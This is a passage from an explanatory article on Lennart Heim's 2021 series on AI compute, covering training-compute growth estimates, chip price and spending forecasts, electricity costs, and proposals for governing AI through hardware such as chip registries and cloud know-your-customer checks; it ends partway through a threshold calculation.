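# Lennart Heim's "Transformative AI and Compute" series and the case for governing AI through computing power

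## What the 2021 series was and how it measured computing power

*Transformative AI and Compute* is a series of posts by Lennart Heim about computing power, or "compute", and its role in the progress of artificial intelligence. Heim published it in September and October 2021 on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, two discussion sites whose readers are strongly interested in AI risk. He took the term "transformative AI" from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, which uses it for AI that brings a change comparable to or larger than the agricultural or industrial revolution. Most of the series measures how much compute AI systems have used and considers how much they may use in future. One short section argues that governments and others could influence AI development by controlling access to hardware.

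Heim wrote the series as a summer fellow of the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative. His mentors were Ashwin Acharya of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank, and Michael Andregg of the hardware company Fathom Radiant. Heim spent about 300 hours on the series and labelled the result "Exploratory to My Best Guess". He had a background in electrical engineering and had researched how to fit machine-learning models onto small devices. He trusted his views on hardware more than his views on what hardware trends mean for AI timelines. He also called the project a test of his interest in the subject, which helps explain its breadth.

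The summary of *Transformative AI and Compute* came out on 23 September. Part 1 explains what compute is and updates an earlier estimate of its growth. Part 2 forecasts chip prices and spending. Part 3, *Compute governance and conclusions*, followed on 14 October. Part 4 is an appendix of research questions, notes on metrics and a list of hardware start-ups. Much of the series is synthesis. When a reader of the LessWrong copy of Part 1 called it a recap, Heim agreed and said the growth estimate was probably its newest part.

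### Operations and the machines that perform them

Compute can mean a quantity, the number of operations a computer carries out to finish a task, or a rate, the number it carries out per second. The usual unit of quantity is the floating-point operation (FLOP), such as one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. The rate is measured in FLOP per second, or FLOP/s. Heim compared the quantity to a distance. Finding the quickest route between two places might take ten million operations, and the time needed to carry them out depends on the computer, just as the time needed to travel a distance depends on the vehicle.

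Researchers often use a unit that combines a rate with a length of time. A petaflop/s-day is the work that a machine running at 10^15 FLOP/s does in one day, and a day has 86,400 seconds:

10^15 FLOP/s × 86,400 s = 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP

Heim rounded this to 10^20, about 16% too high, which matters little for data that span twenty powers of ten.

A computer's speed depends on more than how fast it does arithmetic. In Heim's simplified model, a computer has logic that performs operations, memory that holds inputs and results, and interconnect that moves data between them. If data arrive too slowly, the logic sits idle, and making the logic faster doesn't help. Heim thought this was often the case in modern computers.

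AI systems use compute for training and inference. Training runs examples through a neural network many times and adjusts its numerical parameters along the way. Inference is the use of the finished model, for instance to answer a search query. A training run takes vastly more operations than a single inference, so anyone who steals a trained model can run it with far less compute than its developer used to train it. But inference happens so often that it probably accounts for most AI compute. Heim counted only the final training run, leaving out the dozens or hundreds of trial runs that usually come before it. The resulting figure is a rough proxy for a model's capabilities but a poor measure of its development cost.

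Few developers publish even that figure, so researchers have to reconstruct it. OpenAI's *AI and Compute* (2018), by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, gives two methods and applies both to AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. The first is to count operations. AlexNet needs 0.75 billion add-multiply steps per image, each counted as two FLOP. Amodei and Hernandez tripled this to cover the backward pass that adjusts the parameters, then multiplied by 1.2 million images and 90 passes through the data, and got 0.0054 petaflop/s-days. The second is to multiply the hardware's speed by the training time. AlexNet trained for five and a half days on two graphics processors (GPUs), each with a peak of 1.58 × 10^12 FLOP/s, which gives 0.0058 petaflop/s-days if they ran at an assumed 33% of that peak. The two results agree more closely than usual, since Amodei and Hernandez aimed only to be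 within a factor of two or three.

### How fast training compute has grown

OpenAI concluded from 15 systems that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, a rise of more than 300,000-fold. Heim wanted to know whether this had lasted. He joined a project by Jaime Sevilla, Pablo Villalobos, Matthew Burtell and Juan Felipe Cerón, who were collecting estimates of training compute in a public spreadsheet, and helped add newer systems such as the language model GPT-3 and the protein-structure model AlphaFold. The version he analysed held 57 systems from 1957 to 2021, 45 of them from after 2012. Training compute in this dataset doubled every 18.0 months before 2012 and every 6.2 months after. Fitting a single trend to the whole period gives a doubling time of 11.5 months.

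Over five years, compute grows about 820-fold with Heim's 6.2-month doubling time and about 205,000-fold with OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time. A five-year forecast from 2021 would therefore have predicted training runs 250 times larger with OpenAI's rate than with Heim's. Heim declined to extrapolate. He warned both against assuming that the earlier pace would return and against predicting that new systems would stop using more compute.

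A reader on the forum suspected that the two rates differed because OpenAI and Heim had chosen different kinds of systems. OpenAI had picked results that "used a lot of compute for their time", and a sample chosen that way tends to show fast growth. Heim had included important publications, highly cited ones and record performances on common benchmarks. He replied that OpenAI's criteria were too vague to tell which of his systems met them, and that his own criteria were much the same once he excluded a few models designed to be efficient. With those models included, the doubling time was about 7 months. When another reader asked under the summary whether growth had really slowed, Heim answered that the difference probably came from both the selection of systems and a real slowdown.

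Part 1 contains a partial test using only the period OpenAI studied, from AlexNet to the game-playing system AlphaZero in December 2017. Heim's data for that period gave a doubling time of 3.6 months, close to OpenAI's figure, which suggests that the trend changed after 2017. But his dataset included all of OpenAI's systems, so the two figures were bound to agree to some extent. The test also didn't establish whether the 28 systems released after that period were comparable with the earlier ones.

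The spreadsheet grew and within months led to a larger study, *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), in which Sevilla, Heim and colleagues analysed 123 systems. Heim did part of the work during the Stanford fellowship, according to the acknowledgements. Over the period OpenAI had studied, they found that compute doubled every 3.7 months. For the years since 2010, they separated ordinary systems, for which compute doubled every 5.7 months, from very large corporate projects, for which it doubled every 9.9 months. The large projects began with the Go program AlphaGo in late 2015. On their preferred reading, OpenAI had mixed the two groups, so the arrival of the large projects looked like faster growth.

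That explanation is plausible, but the division it relies on is uncertain. Sevilla and colleagues first picked out the large projects by eye, then chose a statistical threshold to match, and they wrote that they were not confident in the distinction. Their estimates of the doubling time also depend on where the data are split. Across all systems, compute doubled every 3.7 months up to December 2017 and every 4.5 months afterwards, but a single line fitted to both periods gives a doubling time of 5.7 months, longer than either. This can happen because the fitted line for the later period starts well below the point where the earlier one ended.

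Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, now maintains the data. *Data on AI Models* dates the dataset to the 2022 paper, although Heim was already using a version in 2021. The dataset now covers more than 2,700 models. Epoch AI reports that compute grew 4.4× a year across the 428 notable models since 2010 with known dates and compute (the regression printed beneath that headline figure gives 4.7×). Its *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts growth for frontier language models since 2020 at 5× a year, a doubling every 5.2 months. This last sample is much narrower than Heim's because it includes only language models that ranked among the five largest, whereas he pooled vision, language, games and biology and included important systems that weren't especially large.

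| Source | Sample | Period | Doubling time | Growth over five years at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 15 compute-heavy systems | 2012–2018 | 3.4 months | 205,000-fold |
| Heim | 45 notable systems | 2012–2021 | 6.2 months | 820-fold |
| Sevilla and colleagues | 72 ordinary-scale systems | 2010–2022 | 5.7 months | 1,500-fold |
| Sevilla and colleagues | 16 very large systems | 2015–2022 | 9.9 months | 67-fold |
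| Epoch AI | 428 notable models | 2010–2025 | 5.6 months | 1,600-fold |
| Epoch AI | Top-five language models | 2020–2026 | 5.2 months | 3,000-fold |

Training compute has grown at a rate far closer to Heim's than to OpenAI's. GPT-3, from May 2020, took about 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP. The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26. This 1,600-fold rise in just over five years is about twice what Heim's 6.2-month doubling time would give and less than a hundredth of what OpenAI's 3.4 months would give. Larger undisclosed runs may exist.

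Estimates for older systems also get revised. OpenAI's 300,000-fold rise ends at AlphaGo Zero, AlphaGo's 2017 successor, and implies that it took about 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP. Epoch AI's table now lists it at 6.5 × 10^20, more than 200 times less. In early 2021 Alex Lyzhov had argued that growth had stalled, because GPT-3 used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero; on the newer estimate the ratio is nearly 500. Epoch's table still shows fast early growth. Google's translation system of September 2016 used 14,000 times as much compute as AlexNet had four years earlier, doubling every three and a half months. From that system to GPT-3, compute doubled roughly every eight months. Growth did slow, but less than the figures available in 2021 suggested.

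### Why Heim thought compute drives capability

The growth rate of compute matters for AI policy only if more compute produces more capable systems. Heim relied mostly on other people's evidence that it does, and that evidence varied in quality.

Heim began with "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay in which the computer scientist Rich Sutton described a recurring pattern in the history of AI. Researchers build their own knowledge of a problem into a system, which helps for a while. Then progress fades, and the breakthrough comes from a general method, search or learning, that uses more computation. The lesson is bitter because researchers find the losing approach more satisfying. The scaling hypothesis, which Heim took from the writer Gwern Branwen, goes further. Its strong form holds that once someone has found an architecture that scales, training ever larger versions of it is enough to produce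 ever more sophisticated behaviour. Heim cited the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 as evidence and said that both ideas had become more plausible to him as he worked. However, Sutton's essay generalises from past cases, and one successful step in scaling cannot show how far the pattern extends.

Heim also drew on a 2016 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues. The survey told respondents that computing hardware had become 20 times cheaper over ten years and asked how much less progress AI would have made if it had become only 5 times cheaper. The median answer was 50% less. Respondents rated none of the other inputs, which included algorithms, training data and funding, as more important than hardware. The 50% figure is high, because a 5-fold fall is a little over half of a 20-fold fall on a logarithmic scale, so someone who believed that progress depended only on the logarithm of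 hardware cost would have said about 46%. Perhaps the respondents saw the inputs as complements, so that a shortage of any one holds back the rest. Their answers were in any case impressions that nobody could test by rerunning history.

Another kind of argument compares AI training with biology. Several reports that Heim discussed estimate the compute in a human brain, in the learning of a human lifetime, or in the whole evolution of the nervous system. Heim reasoned that if AI training reaches one of these levels and nothing transformative happens, the missing piece is almost certainly algorithmic. If general intelligence is purely a matter of computation and the right algorithms are available, the estimates are rough upper limits on the compute it should require.

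Heim wrote that the relative importance of compute, data and algorithms to AI progress was unclear, though experts seemed to him to agree that compute had mattered at least as much as either of the others. The best measurement he could find was of algorithms. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI found that newer methods could match AlexNet's performance with 44 times less compute, but they could not say whether hardware or algorithms had contributed more to large experiments over the period.

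For Heim, compute stood out because people could count it. OpenAI had already called it "unusually quantifiable". It also varies more or less only in amount, whereas developers can in principle choose data and design algorithms to make a system safer. Heim's best guess was that compute could not itself make an AI system safe. He saw its use in regulating who gets it, which is easier because regulators can measure it.

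### What a FLOP count leaves out

Heim discussed his doubts about the unit in Part 4 of *Transformative AI and Compute*. His biggest concern was utilisation. A chip's data sheet gives its peak FLOP/s, which assumes a perfectly balanced workload, and real programs rarely come near that peak. Ten processors rated at 10 teraflop/s each do not deliver 100 teraflop/s together, because the work must be divided among them and they must exchange results.

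Limited memory bandwidth often keeps chips from reaching their peak FLOP/s. Nvidia's A100, a leading AI chip in 2021, could read its own memory at about 2 terabytes per second and exchange data with neighbouring A100s at up to 600 gigabytes per second, but could transfer only 64 gigabytes per second over a standard connection. Heim concluded that there was a "processing overhang", meaning that chips could calculate faster than memory could supply data, so better bandwidth would raise performance even if peak FLOP/s stayed the same.

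Number format complicates the count further. A 16-bit operation is faster than a 32-bit one and moves less data, and some AI hardware works with integers rather than floating-point numbers. Some papers also count a multiplication followed by an addition as one operation, while others count it as two. Heim did not think ambiguities of that size mattered for the long-run trend. This is reasonable because when compute doubles every six months, a factor-of-two error shifts a system by only six months. Such ambiguities matter much more when comparing two chips or deciding whether a particular model is above or below a fixed threshold.

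Heim expected measurement to become harder as chips grew more specialised, and by 2026 it arguably had. Peak FLOP/s and memory bandwidth tracked progress fairly well while nearly all AI ran on GPUs and similar chips, but they fit newer designs badly. Groq's processors use memory built into the chip instead of the external high-bandwidth memory that analysts usually track, so they score zero on that measure even though they move data many times faster than an Nvidia B200. FuriosaAI's chips use a different basic operation, which performs more computation for each piece of data fetched. Useful output also depends on how chips are deployed. Nvidia has begun to split inference between two sets of chips, one for the phase that needs arithmetic and one for the phase that needs memory, which raises the hardware's useful output without changing its rated FLOP/s.

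These changes distort estimates of hardware capacity more than they distort estimates of training compute. Counting the operations in a network, as Amodei and Hernandez did for AlexNet, gives about the same answer whichever chip runs it. But when a developer keeps its model's design secret, often the only method left is to work backwards from the number of chips and the days they ran, and that result depends on the chip.

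## Its forecasts of chip prices and spending, and what happened

Most of the forecasts in Heim's series come from a 2020 draft report by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, who tried to estimate when a developer could afford to train a transformative system. She compared the compute such a system might need, estimated from biological reference points, with the compute a developer could buy in a given year. Part 2 of *Transformative AI and Compute* covers how much a developer could buy. Heim explained Cotra's numbers, added his own view of hardware, and wrote that he was listing ideas for better forecasts and had no concrete strategy for making them.

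### The effective-compute model

Cotra broke the compute available to a developer into three factors:

effective compute = dollars spent × FLOP per dollar × algorithmic progress

The last factor is how many 2020 FLOP one FLOP in a later year can replace because methods have improved. Cotra expected each factor to grow exponentially at first and then level off.

Because the factors multiply, moderate changes in each produce a very large change in the total. Suppose a developer raises its spending 100-fold over five years. Cotra projected that price-performance (FLOP per dollar) would double every 2.5 years, which gives a factor of 4 over that period. She also projected that better algorithms would halve the compute needed for a task every two to three years, which gives roughly another 4. Hernandez and Brown's measurements on the ImageNet image-recognition benchmark imply a halving every 16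 months, which gives a factor of about 13.5 instead of 4.

With Cotra's rate for algorithms: 100 × 4 × 4 = 1,600

With the ImageNet rate: 100 × 4 × 13.5 = 5,400

In both cases the chips carry out only 400 times as many operations, and better methods account for the rest.

Heim left forecasts of algorithmic progress out of his scope, and the older numbers were further off on this factor than on any other. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve 3× a year, with a plausible range of 2× to 6×. Over five years, that compounds to a factor of 243, or 32 at the bottom of the range. The comparison is loose because the older ImageNet figure covers only one benchmark, but that figure was clearly too low.

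### Why chips can improve faster than Moore's law

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. It isn't a law about speed or price, though people often use it as one. Designers can use extra transistors for memory or for more processor cores, and neither guarantees that a program will run faster. The speed of ordinary processors (CPUs) kept pace with transistor counts until about 2005. After that, makers turned to chips with several cores, which speed up a program only if programmers can divide its work among them.

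When AI developers moved from CPUs to GPUs, performance grew faster than transistor counts. Engineers designed GPUs to draw images, which consists largely of multiplying matrices. These multiplications can be split into independent parts, so a GPU has many small units that work on them at once. Training a neural network requires much the same arithmetic, so developers got a large speed-up without waiting for denser chips. Heim concluded that people overestimate the role of spending if they measure hardware progress by Moore's law and attribute all the remaining growth in AI compute to spending.

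Heim expected chips to keep becoming more specialised. Neil Thompson and Svenja Spanuth had described computing as splitting into two lanes. Applications with enough demand and a narrow enough workload move into a fast lane with their own chips, while the rest stay on general-purpose processors. Bitcoin mining is an extreme case. Miners repeat one short calculation, and chips built only for it are orders of magnitude more efficient than any others. Heim thought AI belonged in the fast lane, and cited Google's TPU, a chip for neural networks, as a step towards specialisation. But AI has no single calculation to build into a chip, and he doubted that the whole field would specialise as far as Bitcoin mining had.

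Cotra's hardware forecast allowed for both better chips and cheaper ones. She described how FLOP per dollar could rise about 144-fold in roughly 20 years:

- more efficient transistors: 3×
- chip designs suited to deep learning, with lower-precision numbers and faster connections: 6×
- chip makers spreading research costs over longer product cycles: 2×
- buyers keeping chips longer before they become obsolete: 2×
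- economies of scale, specialisation and closer optimisation: 2×

The first two factors make chips better by a combined 18×, and the other three make them 8× cheaper. Heim concluded that compute could keep getting cheaper even if chip technology stalled, because a stable design is cheaper to produce. The 144-fold figure implies a doubling every 2.8 years, a little slower than the 2.5 years in Cotra's main forecast. She called her hardware estimates "unusually unstable" and expected that a hardware expert could easily change her mind.

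Cotra's rate has held up well so far. She expected price-performance to double every 2.5 years, which is growth of 1.32× a year, and Epoch AI puts the historical rate at 1.35×. Epoch AI finds faster growth since 2023, at 1.49× a year, but price-performance barely moved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. These gains came from new generations of chips, so the half of Cotra's estimate in which chips get cheaper because product cycles slow down remains untested. Even with better chips, GPU rental prices rose by about 30% in early 2026 because demand exceeded supply, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

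Specialised chips have become a large part of the market, as Heim expected. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Broadcom, which supplies TPUs to Google, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, with the combined computing power of 2 million Nvidia H100s. At the end of 2025, a single Amazon campus in Indiana, used by the AI developer Anthropic, held Amazon-designed Trainium chips equal to around 500,000 H100s. These chips still run many kinds of neural network, so they are less specialised than single-purpose Bitcoin miners.

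### Spending or better hardware?

In Part 4 of *Transformative AI and Compute*, Heim marked as especially important the question of how much of the growth in training compute came from spending and how much from better hardware. The answer affects how long the growth can last, since budgets are limited. Several earlier writers had credited spending, because compute was growing far faster than FLOP per dollar. Heim initially guessed that hardware was improving faster than Moore's law, which would leave more room for growth before budgets ran out.

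Epoch AI has since split the growth into its parts, using models released from 2018 onwards that were among the ten largest at the time.

| Source of growth | Increase per year | Approximate share |
|---|---|---|
| More chips per training run | 1.69× | 40% |
| Longer training runs | 1.53× | 33% |
| Faster chips | 1.41× | 27% |

The shares are on a logarithmic scale, which suits factors that multiply. The three rates multiply to 3.6× a year, while measured training compute grew 4.2× a year. The two figures differ because Epoch AI's data had different gaps for each factor. For models with all three figures, the product grew 4.3× a year. Epoch AI left out a possible fourth factor, better utilisation of the chips, because it had estimates for only 22 models.

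A developer that uses more chips for longer has to pay for more chip-hours, so nearly three quarters of the growth came from spending. Chip speed grew 1.41× a year, doubling every two years, which is the pace of Moore's law. This is mild evidence against Heim's guess. If the data start in 2017 instead of 2018, chip speed grows 1.6× a year. His point about the move from CPUs to GPUs also concerns an earlier period, since developers of large models had already made that move by 2018.

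One of the three sources of growth, longer training runs, may soon run out. A developer that starts a run later can use better chips and algorithms, so beyond a certain length of run it would do better to wait. Epoch AI puts that length at about nine months and expects the largest runs to reach it around 2027, give or take two years. Training compute would then grow about 2.4× a year from more and faster chips alone, unless developers added chips more quickly to compensate.

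### How close spending has come to its ceiling

In 2021, spending on AI training seemed to be growing too fast to last, but still far below its limit. Heim estimated that the most expensive training run described in a published paper, for DeepMind's StarCraft-playing system AlphaStar, cost roughly $1 million. Cotra used the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme, at around 0.5% of US GDP for four years, as a guide to what a country will spend on something it badly wants. She thought AI could justify more, up to 1% of the largest country's GDP, which for the United States in 2020 was about $200 billion, or 200,000 times the cost of AlphaStar. Ryan Carey had used the same 1% in 2018 and calculated that spending would reach it within 3.5 to 10 years if the trend OpenAI had found continued.

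This ceiling applied to one final training run, which is a small part of what companies spend on AI. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated the cost of such runs. It counted electricity and the value the hardware lost during the run, since the owner can reuse the chips afterwards. By this method, OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4 cost $40 million to train, on hardware that cost $800 million to buy. Training costs had grown 2.4× a year since 2016, and at that rate the largest run would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. Epoch AI's 2026 figure for this growth is higher, at 3.5× a year.

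Companies spend much more on compute than these runs cost. Epoch AI finds that the final run accounts for less than a quarter of research compute spending at OpenAI and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. The rest goes to experiments and models the companies never release. Serving customers is a further expense. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. OpenAI's president testified that it would spend $50 billion in 2026.

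Investment in data centres is larger still. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent more than $210 billion on capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, and expect to spend $720–740 billion over the full year. These totals are an imperfect guide to AI investment because they include spending unrelated to AI and leave out data centres that the companies lease (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026, *The AI Buildout and the Economy*). Epoch AI expected worldwide capital spending on AI to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, equal to about 3% of US GDP.

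| Spending | Amount | Share of US GDP of $33 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's final training run (2023) | $40 million | 0.0001% |
| Largest training run, projected for the start of 2027 | $1 billion | 0.003% |
| OpenAI's compute, 2026 | $50 billion | 0.15% |
| Amazon's capital expenditure, 2026 | $220 billion | 0.7% |
| Worldwide AI capital spending, 2026 | near $1 trillion | 3% |

A $1 billion training run is still less than 1/300 of Cotra's ceiling of 1% of US GDP, but the industry's total spending has passed that level. Some of this spending is outside the United States. Juniewicz (2026) estimates in *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP* that AI investment within the country was about 0.8% of GDP in the first quarter of 2026.

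Spending on a single training run also has less room to grow than Cotra's ceiling of 1% of US GDP suggests, because a run needs far more hardware than it uses up. GPT-4's chips cost 20 times as much to buy as the training run itself. At that ratio, a run costing 1% of US GDP would need chips worth over $6 trillion, more than six years of worldwide AI investment at the 2026 level. Longer runs would lower the ratio, but a developer would probably run short of chips well before its spending on a run reached Cotra's figure.

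There are already signs of financial strain. Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, reports that Amazon's free cash flow fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion in a year. The leading AI developers' compute has so far grown faster than the industry's total, partly because they have taken a larger share of its chips. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had only 20–30% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Once they have most of it, their compute can grow no faster than the total. Epoch AI calculates that growth of 4× a year would then require capital spending to more than double annually, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, which would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically. Heim's judgement that the growth was unsustainable but could continue much further looks right, though much of that further growth has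 now happened.

### Electricity as a cost and as a limit

In a footnote to *Transformative AI and Compute*, Heim estimated that the cost of electricity was negligible compared with the price of hardware. He wrote that an Nvidia A100 costs $200,000 to $300,000 to buy and draws about 6.5 kilowatts at its peak, which comes to $6,800 a year at $0.12 per kilowatt-hour.

These figures almost certainly describe a server with eight A100s. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), which Heim co-wrote, reports that xAI's Colossus had 200,000 newer chips in March 2025, cost $7 billion in hardware and needed 300 megawatts. That is $35,000 and 1.5 kilowatts per chip. Heim's numbers divided by eight are $25,000–37,500 and 0.8 kilowatts, about what one would expect for an A100. The slip doesn't affect his conclusion, because he took the power and the price from the same machine.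 Electricity came to 2–3% of the purchase price per year.

The share is also small in later estimates. Cottier and colleagues put energy at 2–6% of the cost of developing four large models, including staff. In Epoch AI's cost model of a data centre with one gigawatt of computing equipment, electricity is about $0.6 billion of the $8.5 billion annual cost, or 7%. theCUBE Research, an analyst firm, objects that the price of the chips hides the importance of power. Once an owner has paid for the chips, electricity is the largest cost of running them, so it is a major factor in how long to keep old ones in use.

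Heim treated electricity as a cost, but by 2026 the harder problem was getting enough of it in one place. Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips major makers had sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 gigawatts, including cooling and other equipment, which is comparable to New York State's peak demand. The power capacity of the largest single data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to its *AI energy use*.

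Some of Epoch AI's researchers nevertheless argue that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think. The cost figures give this view some support, because doubling the price of electricity would raise the annual cost of Epoch AI's model data centre by only about 7%. AI companies can therefore afford to outbid other users or pay for their own generators. But paying more doesn't remove the delay. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, and in October 2026 Microsoft cut its planned capital spending for the year by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late delivering capacity.

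## The case for governing AI through its hardware

Heim turned from forecasting compute to governing it in Part 3 of his series, in a section only a few paragraphs long. He gave three reasons why compute might be easier to govern than talent, ideas or data:

- It takes up physical space. The largest computing centres are the size of football fields, which makes them easier to track than software, and a few cloud providers such as Amazon and Google dominate the supply.
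- It needs large amounts of energy, and water for cooling.
- Its supply chain is highly concentrated, which could help governments monitor and control it.

Heim credited these reasons to Anderljung and Carlier's *Some AI Governance Research Ideas* (2021), a list of project suggestions from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. Markus Anderljung, who wrote the part on compute, had argued that compute is easier to detect, because it uses energy and takes up space, and that few companies control its supply chain. Heim split the first reason in two and added the cloud providers, which Anderljung had discussed separately.

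Elsewhere in the series, Heim adds that compute is easier to measure than the other inputs to AI, though controlling it cannot by itself make a system safe.

Heim also reported a near-consensus in AI governance on restricting access to compute for "less cautious actors". He based this on initial research and conversations, and he meant agreement on the goal, not on specific policies. Even agreement on the goal looks doubtful, because Anderljung, his main source, wanted the United States to use its control over advanced chips sparingly, at least at first. Anderljung thought most of the value of that control lay in making countries depend on one another and letting governments see where chips went.

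In a footnote, Heim thought it "somewhat likely" that governments would tighten export rules for AI hardware and might legally classify it as weapons within decades. The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China a year later.

Heim's section does not use the word "excludable", which is now central to the case for compute governance. He explains how a government could find large amounts of compute, but explains less well how it could keep anyone from using them, even though that was the policy he had in mind. He came closest when he noted that Google offered its TPUs only as a service, which implies that Google can refuse a customer.

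### Four properties of hardware

Sastry, Heim and colleagues set out the mature form of the argument in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Heim was one of the paper's three corresponding authors, and several of its 19 authors were then at OpenAI. OpenAI builds frontier models, so it has an interest in how governments regulate them. Heim, Anderljung and colleagues called suspicion of bias for this reason "healthy" in GovAI's summary of the paper, *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*.

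Sastry and colleagues argued that compute is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and that its supply chain is concentrated. Their argument for detectability combines Heim's points about space and energy and supports them with better evidence. Heim had cited a 2013 source on supercomputer centres, while the 2024 paper describes an Amazon cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips that needs more than 25 megawatts, not counting networking, storage and cooling. It also cites an estimate that only about 140 data centres worldwide had a capacity above 100 megawatts in 2023. Inspectors could plausibly keep track of that many sites, though finding a data centre doesn't reveal what its computers are doing.

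The most important addition is excludability, which means that whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. Chips are also rivalrous, since capacity that one user occupies is unavailable to everyone else. Published data and algorithms are neither excludable nor rivalrous, because anyone can copy them at almost no cost. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed. Heim's 2021 goal of restricting careless developers required both finding them and refusing them compute, and excludability makes the refusal possible.

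Heim discussed quantifiability in 2021 but left it out of his list of features. It belongs there because a rule needs a limit that both regulator and developer can check. Officials can count chips and look up the speed, memory and bandwidth of each chip model. Talent has no comparable measure. Citation counts, for instance, favour older researchers and vary by field.

Heim had already listed the concentrated supply chain, but Sastry and colleagues gave it a larger role by arguing that it strengthens the other three properties. If one company makes nearly all of a product, a government can count the units as they leave the factory and block sales there. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC uses them to make most of the world's advanced AI chips, and Nvidia designed over 90% of data-centre GPUs. Google's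 and Amazon's own chips have since made design less concentrated, but TSMC makes those too.

Sastry and colleagues rated compute against the other inputs to AI and against the finished model:

| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |
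| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

These ratings are judgements, and some could change. Leading developers had stopped publishing their latest algorithms by 2023, according to *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era*, a podcast interview from the careers charity 80,000 Hours (Wiblin and Harris, 2023). Secrecy makes algorithms more excludable, which reduces compute's advantage over them.

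In the 2024 paper, Sastry and colleagues argued that regulating harmful uses of AI, as governments do with most products, would not be enough for the most severe risks. Heim had left open whether governments should regulate AI's inputs at all, even if compute is the easiest one to govern. The paper gives two reasons for doing so. A copy of a trained model needs relatively little hardware to run, so regulators could not find every copy after a leak or theft. A model can also do great harm without wide use, for example if one person uses it to design a pathogen and then shares the design. Training still requires a large and visible cluster. Heim had pointed out in 2021 that a stolen model is cheap to run, and the 2024 paper made this a reason to intervene before anyone deploys the model.

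### What governments could do with it

Heim's 2021 section concentrated on restricting access. Sastry and colleagues described three broader uses of compute: visibility, allocation and enforcement.

Visibility means knowing who is developing and using advanced AI. An international chip registry is one way to get it. Manufacturers would give each AI chip a unique identifier, and sellers and resellers would report every transfer to a ledger that auditors could check. The concentrated supply chain makes a registry more feasible, because it would be very hard to build a secret factory for unregistered chips of similar quality. How to add an identifier cheaply without damaging the chip was still an open question.

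Allocation means changing who gets compute. The most ambitious example is a compute reserve, which one or more governments would create by buying most or all cutting-edge AI chips at market prices. The reserve's managers would resell or rent out the chips at a pace they judged safe. They might review the evidence every six months and, if progress seemed too fast, fill only half of each order and hold the rest until the next review. They could recover some of the cost by renting out the held chips for graphics or low-risk AI work.

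Allocation can also widen access to compute. Heim predicted in 2021 that publicly funded AI groups would fall behind industry unless they spent heavily on computing, much as high-energy physicists spend on equipment. By 2024 the United States and Britain had begun to provide public compute for researchers.

Enforcement means preventing or punishing violations of rules, and hardware could do some of this automatically. Sastry and colleagues suggested chips that communicate at full speed with a small, approved group of other chips and only slowly with any others. A buyer could still use them for modest workloads but couldn't efficiently combine thousands of them to train a large model. This would be narrower than a ban on sales, but no such chips existed in 2024. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that chips that securely count their own operations need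 18 months to four years of development and another four years to come into wide enough use.

"Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence" (2024) reports that its authors differed significantly over which of these policies, if any, would be desirable, and it warns that such policies could threaten privacy and concentrate power. In 2021, Heim had also found no consensus on specific policies.

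### Cloud providers as a point of control

Most AI developers rent their chips from a cloud company or have a partnership with one, so a government can reach many developers through a few firms. In the 2023 interview with Wiblin and Harris, Heim estimated that fewer than 100 organisations, and probably fewer than 30, used more than 1,000 chips for a couple of months at a time. He wanted "to some degree a registry" of everyone with more than 5,000 chips. He also saw an advantage in renting chips over selling them, because a cloud provider can cut off a customer at any time, while a seller has much less control over a chip once it has left the country.

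In October 2023, Janet Egan and Heim developed this into a proposal for the US government to make cloud providers carry out Know Your Customer checks, which banks already use against money laundering. In Ansari's description of such checks, a provider would find out who owns and runs the customer and what it wants the compute for. Egan and Heim also wanted providers to add up each customer's chip-hours and set warnings for when the total reached fixed fractions of a legal threshold. Providers would not need to look at customers' data or code.

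A threshold of 10^26 operations, the figure in several laws, shows how this could work. An H100 performs at most about 10^15 operations per second in the 16-bit format common in training, so the minimum is:

10^26 operations ÷ 10^15 operations per second = 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 28 million chip-hours

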